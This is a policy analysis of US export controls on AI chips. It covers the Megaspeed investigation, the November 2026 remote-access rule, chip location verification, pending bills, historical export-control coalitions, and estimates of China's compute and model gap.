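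ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments on the history of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents and Singaporean officers checked Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation but hasn't charged the company. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia is also investigating.

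Megaspeed allegedly diverted chips to China, but it denies wrongdoing. US officials also suspect a former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Nvidia could not inspect some shipments. That is hard to reconcile with his assurance, which Infobae reported in early November, that Nvidia had examined all of Megaspeed's sites and counted every unit.

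Selling advanced chips to Megaspeed could have violated export controls even if no chip ever reached China. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the company began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business and that the US government is also investigating who owns it. If its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, suppliers have needed a licence to sell it advanced chips since November 2023. If it is Singaporean, Nvidia could sell to it without a licence, and most lawyers would have said that it could rent the chips to Alibaba.

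Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Commerce had been too slow to act, and that his department had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the department, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. BIS announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which shows that Treasury has gained influence.

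On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than proof. Alibaba called the listing of its unit a mistake.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that listing Megaspeed would have almost no effect. The Commerce Department had left out the footnote that extends American authority to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answers this well by pointing out that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide, so the omission affects only weaker chips.

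### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS published its interim final rule on remote access (RIN 0694-AK50) on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. An interim final rule binds companies while the agency takes comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule adds a section, 744.24, to the Export Administration Regulations. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted customers. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. For the H100, the limit works out as:

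12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore provide restricted customers with up to 757 H100s, or about 95 eight-chip servers, which would draw roughly a megawatt. The limit for Nvidia's newer B200s is 333 chips.

That is small by current standards but not trivial. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model it released in December 2024, took 2.79 million H800 chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. On 757 chips, the same training would take about five months.

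An operator can't avoid the limit simply by splitting its capacity between buildings. BIS adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the links are only digital. Ten sites with 700 H100s each would exceed the limit if they worked together on one training run.

But the rule apparently wouldn't cover ten unconnected sites. A Chinese company could use each site for a separate job, such as answering users' questions, that doesn't require the sites to exchange data. The rule is therefore better at preventing large training runs than limiting the total compute a Chinese company rents. If the sites belong to ten different operators, the operators may not know about one another.

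Law firms' summaries also differ on whether the 12 million limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together. National Law Review (2026) refers to access for "a company", while Holland & Knight refers to "companies". If each customer had its own limit, a large data centre could serve dozens of them without a licence, which would defeat much of the limit's purpose.

The new rule restricts the same companies as the 2023 rule, those with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It also covers unrestricted customers that rent chips for the benefit of such a company. Holland & Knight give the example of a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to it.

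Suppliers must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

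The obligations continue after delivery. If a Brazilian data centre bought 5,000 H100s for local customers and two years later wanted to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent, a Chinese technology company, it would first need a licence. The supplier must have warned the data centre of this requirement when selling the chips.

Data centres that already served restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. Data centres that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future chip exports rather than the rental itself, perhaps because BIS had said for years that renting was outside its powers.

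BIS has exempted computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media, provided that someone files a report. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an inspector can't easily tell what the chip was used for before the visit.

Past rentals are the most contentious part. BIS now maintains that its older controls on Chinese-owned companies always covered a data centre if such a company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of the computing power. It advises suppliers who thought otherwise to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, which is understandable given the opinions of 2009 and 2014. On BIS's reading, Megaspeed's suppliers could have violated the controls simply because of how much computing power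 Megaspeed rented to Alibaba. Nvidia had asked its buyers to rent no more than half of their capacity to Chinese companies, so it was aware that the limit might be there.

### Countries and chip designers

The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, and also covers moving chips within those countries. In reviewing applications, BIS considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence if the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, products, quantities and TPP. The requirement could expand to other countries. BIS has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access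 to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Under separate rules for the United Arab Emirates, chips going there need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies that the US government has approved in advance. By July 2026, the US Commerce Department had relaxed its controls so that the Emirati government could get AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026).

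The rule also makes it harder for a designer to understate a chip's power. Manufacturers now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere if BIS hasn't approved or authorised the designer. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption, although Israel isn't the country BIS is worried about.

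### Inspections and location checks

All of these requirements depend on someone checking compliance. BIS can send agents to see whether chips are where the buyer said they would be, but it has few people to do this. The Center for a New American Security has pointed out that BIS relied on a single export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. A visit also shows only which chips were there that day.

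Location verification would let officials check more often and from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it with a secret key in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than:

maximum distance = speed of light × (total time − time the chip needs to answer) ÷ 2

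The division by 2 accounts for the message travelling both ways. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 6 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 900 km away, even if it answered instantly. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. In practice, signals travel through fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip would be less than 600 km away.

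A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so the chip can appear farther from the server than it is, but not closer. The method therefore works well for proving that a chip in Kuala Lumpur isn't in China. It can't identify the building, though, and a slow network can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where it should be. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also have a machine in Malaysia answer for a chip in China. If a smuggled chip never connects to the server, officials learn only that it is missing.

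Nvidia's version, software called Fleet Intelligence, collects network delays and readings such as temperature and power use. Each chip signs the data with a certificate installed during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). In early November, Nvidia required cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol their chips if they wanted to be official partners. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. BIS will be able to use the results in its audits.

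Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power, even if all are B200s. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to customers who refuse.

### The bills in Congress

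The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips, and lets it choose between methods, including location checks and periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that periodic inspections give an operator time to move the evidence, and that inspectors should come at random or with very little notice. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is sensible. Commerce could address it by using surprise visits, which the bill doesn't forbid.

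The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House. It would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access itself if the use of the chips could seriously threaten American security or foreign policy, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The November rule has to rely on the movement or changed use of chips, so an explicit power over rentals would give it a stronger legal basis. Nvidia says it supports writing the rule into law.

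Neither bill was law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The leaders also agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips like the B200 to China for at least 18 months and has its own provisions against remote access. Both chambers still had to vote, but the measures had a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

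### Objections

Nvidia now requires location tracking of its own customers, which greatly weakens the earlier argument by Nvidia and other chip companies that it was untested and perhaps not technically feasible. The companies' better argument is that identifying suspicious buyers is the government's responsibility. Nvidia has said that it follows the law as written and that officials should identify these buyers, since a chipmaker can't investigate its customers' customers as a government can. But Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips, so it has considerable power to demand answers from buyers. After Nvidia's general counsel testified, Representative Brian Mast said the company had probably had the controls of a video game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

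Host countries have reason to complain that American officials are regulating who may rent space in their data centres. The exemption for American-owned companies also means that Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. BIS can reply that it has much more power over an American parent company if something goes wrong. Malaysia has mostly chosen to cooperate. Its government says it won't let anyone use the country to get around export controls, and it plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. It is also telling data centres not to host or serve the seven companies that Commerce listed in November.

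Beijing objects that tracking could hide backdoors that would let the United States bypass a chip's security, and in 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained any. Nvidia denied that they did, and software experts told Reuters that a company could verify a chip's location without weakening its security. A timed reply doesn't give anyone control over the chip. But Fleet Intelligence collects much more than a timed reply, and a customer outside the United States may reasonably want to know what Nvidia does with the other data.

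## Why do export controls need other countries?

Most goods with military uses have suppliers in several countries, so when one government blocks a sale, the buyer can often go to another country. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes a case from 1976, when an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind because France offered comparable ones. But the committee of Western governments that had to approve the sale turned it down, since France had never admitted to selling its own. The Soviet Union got French presses, and Cyril Bath lost the order. AI chips are unusual because practically every advanced chip depends on American technology, so the United States can control them with little help from other governments.

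Suppose two countries, A and B, can each supply a machine that would help a rival's armed forces. The sale brings a total profit of 10, which A and B split if both sell. If the rival gets the machine from either of them, both suffer a loss of security worth 8. The table gives A's result first:

| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A sells | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

A and B each do better by selling, whatever the other does. Both therefore sell and end up at −3, although they would have been at 0 if both had refused.

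Now suppose the loss of security is 12. Selling alone brings 10 − 12 = −2, so a country that trusts the other to refuse will refuse too. Coalitions are therefore easier to hold together for goods that every member considers dangerous. A powerful member can also change these payoffs by punishing sales or rewarding restraint, and the United States has tried both since the start of the Cold War.

### CoCom

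The committee in the Cyril Bath case was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and six Western European countries agreed to form it in November 1949. It had 15 members by 1953, including Japan and West Germany, and eventually 17. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. It had no treaty, and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions.

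CoCom had separate lists for arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 170 by August 1954 and 149 by 1976.

American money helped hold the coalition together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only $1.8 billion. A 1951 law threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods, though the United States never carried out the threat. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed anyway, and officials in Bonn and Paris still called CoCom useful in 1979. So the allies probably saw some danger in Soviet arms themselves.

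A company needed an exception to sell an embargoed item, and any member could block it. Members still approved most requests. In 1977, they approved 836 of 1,087 requests and rejected 31, while the rest were pending or withdrawn. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 rejected requests, yet American companies had made 419 of the 1,087, partly because they led the world in computers. Some Europeans suspected that Washington delayed their requests to protect American sales.

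According to the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), a briefing note from the early 1980s that the agency later released, CoCom's unanimity rule strengthened controls when members agreed but gave each member a veto when they didn't. The note describes CoCom's reliance on honest reporting by exporters as perhaps its greatest weakness.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In 1980 Soviet buyers began looking for machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, after an American spy ring told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, sold them four milling machines for $17.4 million. Each could move along nine axes at once, and CoCom's rules forbade sales of machines with three or more. The company therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had two axes and would go to a civilian site in Leningrad. Kongsberg,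 a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the control computers and told its own government a similar story. Toshiba Machine later sold four more machines, disguised as drilling equipment, for $10.7 million.

Pentagon officials estimated that regaining the American lead would cost $25 billion to $30 billion. Estimates of the damage range from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), so the true cost is very uncertain. But even the lowest estimate is about 35 times what the Soviet Union paid for all eight machines, and most of the cost fell on the United States, which earned nothing from the sale.

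The Reagan administration opposed sanctions on the companies. A paper in the CIA's files argues that the most effective remedy was for Japan, Norway and the other members to improve the common system. The chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account, only partly supports this, because Japan seems to have responded to public pressure rather than private evidence. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, after the United States had presented its evidence to CoCom. Japan, which had already rejected American evidence twice in 1986, denied involvement again. It began investigating only after the American press had reported the case and Congress had taken an interest, and it had admitted the violations by July 1987.

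Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and promised to more than double its 34 inspectors. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives in 1988, but only for supplying parts and software. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Congress imposed sanctions that August. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reports that CoCom's members had meanwhile agreed to enforce their rules better and shorten the list.

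Congress also accepted the basic argument for coalitions. From 1988, American law forbade unilateral national security controls on goods that buyers could get elsewhere, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members and other states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. It now has 42 members, not including China. The members keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself whether to license a sale, and no member can veto another's exports. If one approves a sale of certain goods that another has recently refused, it only has to tell the others.

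Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement need a consensus to change its control lists, so Russia can block controls on technology that other members want to keep from it. This became a serious obstacle after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several Western governments and Japan responded by adopting similar national controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024, for example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, with a licence exception for countries that had adopted equivalent ones. This approach works among governments that already agree, but it leaves out many countries that could become suppliers. The Wassenaar lists also don't include the American thresholds for AI chips.

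### Computers and satellites

A control can also fail without any ally breaking ranks, because the product becomes ordinary. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of powerful computers to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. It measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences above these levels:

| Announced | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
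|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Ordinary processors kept getting faster, and buyers could link many small machines to do the work of a large one. From 1997 exporters also had to notify the government before selling these countries a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. In 1999 Apple's new Power Mac G4 desktop came under the restrictions, and Apple made an advertisement showing it surrounded by tanks.

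The main threshold for AI chips has been 4,800 TPP since 2022. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released that year, already exceeds it, at about 5,285. But frontier training still depends on large numbers of data-centre chips, so consumer hardware hasn't made this control obsolete in the same way.

Satellites are a better example of foreign competition. In the 1990s American satellite companies helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, and critics said this had improved China's missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's list of arms from March 1999. Even sales to allies then required arms licences for satellites and their parts. The European manufacturer Alcatel began selling satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so China could launch them on its own rockets.

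Industry groups have often claimed that the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That comparison starts four years before the controls changed, so it can't show how much of the fall they caused. The American share of manufacturing revenue, also commonly quoted, fell less, from about 63% to about 40%. The telecoms bust also reduced orders after 2000, and European manufacturers were already getting stronger. The controls probably reduced American companies' sales, but the market-share figures don't show by how much. In 2013 Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's list, though it kept the ban on exports to China.

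### The Netherlands and Japan

When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, American companies lost sales that ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan could still make. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but didn't publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion machines, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water. Neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch had kept ASML's more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019.

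In the meantime, China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and by one estimate Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Those machines need maintenance, and the allies' rules differ most on who can provide it. American companies can't service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains.

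The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would force the allies to close such gaps. As introduced in April 2026, it would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also have restricted sales and servicing to all facilities of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Supporters say Chinese companies otherwise buy machines for older factories and move them to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

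The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment. ASML would find this hard to ignore because its machines contain American parts, including light sources that it makes in San Diego. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that, as a concession, companies would be able to service restricted machines with American permission, which an earlier draft would have banned.

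The Dutch government objects to the method as well as the cost. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands wouldn't "have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Sjoerdsma would ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passed, according to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill.

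Its sponsors have a fair point that American toolmakers have given up servicing work for a common aim while their competitors still do it. But the Dutch have given up sales too, and have tightened their rules several times since 2023. China still provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, which helps pay for the research that keeps the company ahead. A threat may also get compliance now but make the next request harder. CoCom lasted for decades after American aid had shrunk because its members still considered it useful, and a coalition that rests mainly on American threats wouldn't have that support.

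### Chips as a reward

The United States also offers access to AI chips in return for cooperation. The Emirati AI company G42 began removing Chinese equipment in 2023 to work with American suppliers, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following year. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a partnership that includes a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to press reports, a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The Emirates promised to protect the technology from diversion and to invest in American data centres.

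Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Washington has since loosened its rules for the Emirates, but many shipments there still need a licence.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is meant to reach many more countries. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications for particular foreign markets. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The packages remain subject to export controls, so being selected doesn't guarantee a licence.

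Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the whole supply chain from minerals to models. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* quotes an official statement that the coalition isn't about isolating others, but an Indian news report, *भारत को 'AI किल स्विच' का डर नहीं* (2026), describes its purpose as building an AI supply chain without China. By October 2026 the coalition had 24 signatories, and Taiwan was taking part without having signed, according to The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* notes that the declaration doesn't appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would.

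One practical benefit is a planned system called Pax Pass, which would speed up members' shipments of AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The Philippines also hopes for data centres, mineral processing and perhaps a chip factory.

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They promised to set up working groups and to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. CoCom's members, by contrast, had a common list and could block one another's exports. The Netherlands, whose cooperation matters most for chipmaking machines, belongs to Pax Silica but did not sign the declaration.

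### Countries in between

Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration four days before BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going there, so signing it evidently doesn't exempt a country from controls. Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but won't tolerate companies that use false statements to get around them. In 2025 it prosecuted three men for fraud over server sales.

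Malaysia has taken a similar approach, requiring permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. It has also shown some interest in alternatives. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei processors, but her office withdrew the remarks within days. The Emirates have mostly sided with the United States, at least for their largest AI projects, but they must keep convincing the US government that the chips are safe there.

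India has joined Pax Silica but remembers earlier American refusals to sell it technology. In the 1980s Washington wouldn't sell it the Cray supercomputer it wanted, so the Indian government set up its own programme, which produced the PARAM supercomputer in 1991. Critics of export controls often cite PARAM to show that a country that can't rely on American permission will find or build a substitute. But PARAM used British processors, so India had reduced its dependence on one foreign supplier by relying on another.

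American officials can also reply that countries don't have many other sources of AI chips yet. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei has grown since then, but it has to supply a large Chinese market before it can equip data centres in Malaysia or the Gulf. A country that switched to Chinese chips would depend on Beijing, which has restricted exports of its own.

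The critics' argument is stronger for chipmaking machines, where the buyers are in China itself. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the Hindustan Times reports. Foreign controls gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy local equipment, but Beijing had been subsidising its toolmakers for years before 2022, so some of that growth would have happened anyway.

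## Have the chip controls achieved their aims?

American officials have given several reasons for restricting chips. When BIS put the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it wanted to keep chipmaking technology from "supporting China's military modernization efforts". The Commerce Department describes the purpose of export controls more broadly as "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". BIS has also said it wants to limit China's ability to make advanced chips. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated chips as something to trade, saying that Nvidia had to resume sales to China to get Chinese shipments of essential materials moving again, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

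A control can serve one of these aims and fail another. If China made poor chips but trained excellent models on rented ones, the controls would have slowed its chip industry without preserving an American lead in AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the lead in AI matters most and that analysts pay too much attention to semiconductors.

The military aim is the hardest to judge, because most of the evidence is secret. The public evidence isn't encouraging. In January 2024 Reuters reported that, according to tender documents, Chinese military institutes had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. Many military uses, such as recognising vehicles in drone footage, need few chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, and one percent of that would equip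 several military laboratories. The controls may make the Chinese military compete with companies for scarce chips, but they can't plausibly cut off its supply entirely.

### How much computing power does China have?

The United States has far more AI computing power than China by every available measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, puts about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such estimates as lower bounds for China, because researchers can verify only some of its systems. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracked chips instead of supercomputers, using customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

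Counting by owner gives China a lower share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, but leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for those would raise it to 8% or 9%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gets about 11% from the same ownership data by measuring electrical power instead of computing power. Part of the difference is that Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*:

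170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 ≈ 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent

A large installation of real H100s uses about 1.25 kW per chip. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so the same training run would take far longer at Horinger.

Export controls explain only part of the gap. Americans invest 23 times as much private money in AI as the Chinese do, according to The Next Web's (2026) summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies would therefore probably have bought fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. But the controls must account for some of the difference, because Chinese companies wouldn't need smugglers if they could buy all the chips they wanted.

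### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2025 figure is four times the maximum that the head of BIS had given Congress, so at least one of the two figures is badly wrong. Foreign parts are a likely explanation for the difference. A teardown of the best Ascend chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American controls of December 2024 took effect.

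Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of where Huawei will get memory for this year's chips illustrates how dependent the company still is:

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

Together these chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make the equivalent of roughly a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

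Manufacturing yield is another limit. A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. If a factory left 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an assumed figure, since SMIC doesn't publish its own), 26% of its dies would be good at 665 mm², the size in Huawei's 2025 chip, and 45% at 400 mm², the size in its 2026 chip. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies for this reason. But smaller dies hold fewer transistors, and SMIC already fits only half as many into each square millimetre as TSMC will for Nvidia's next generation. Huawei's best chip in 2026 therefore has about half the computing power of the four-year-old H100.

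The controls have worked best against China's chip industry. SMIC can't buy the machines that would let it catch up with TSMC, and Huawei can't legally buy enough memory. Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's for serving models to users, where memory speed often matters more than computing power. If Huawei's latest chip costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting thousands of them into one system. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

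### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model in March 2026 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one had 1,464. The Next Web describes this as a lead of less than three percentage points. That is misleading, because the ratings work like chess ratings and have no natural zero. A difference of 39 points means that people should prefer the American model with a probability of:

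1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The American model would win about 56 out of 100 comparisons decided by votes on short answers. But these votes are a poor test of difficult work such as long programming projects. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

That is less than the compute gap would suggest. Developers have increased the compute they use to train notable models by about 4.1 times a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If compute alone determined quality, and American developers had 7.2 times as much of it (72% of the world's total against 10%), Chinese developers would trail by:

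ln 7.2 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 1.4 years

This is a crude calculation, because a country's total compute isn't the compute behind its best model. Still, Chinese developers have probably found ways to offset much of their disadvantage. They have made training more efficient. They also rent chips abroad, and followers can learn from published research without repeating every failed experiment. Some train on the answers of stronger models, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through fraudulent accounts. (Anthropic lobbies for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in the matter.)

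Delay also accounts for some of it. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its sudden fame in January 2025, on H800 chips from before the October 2023 limits. V3 was mostly evidence that the first version of the controls had been too loose, though many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed.

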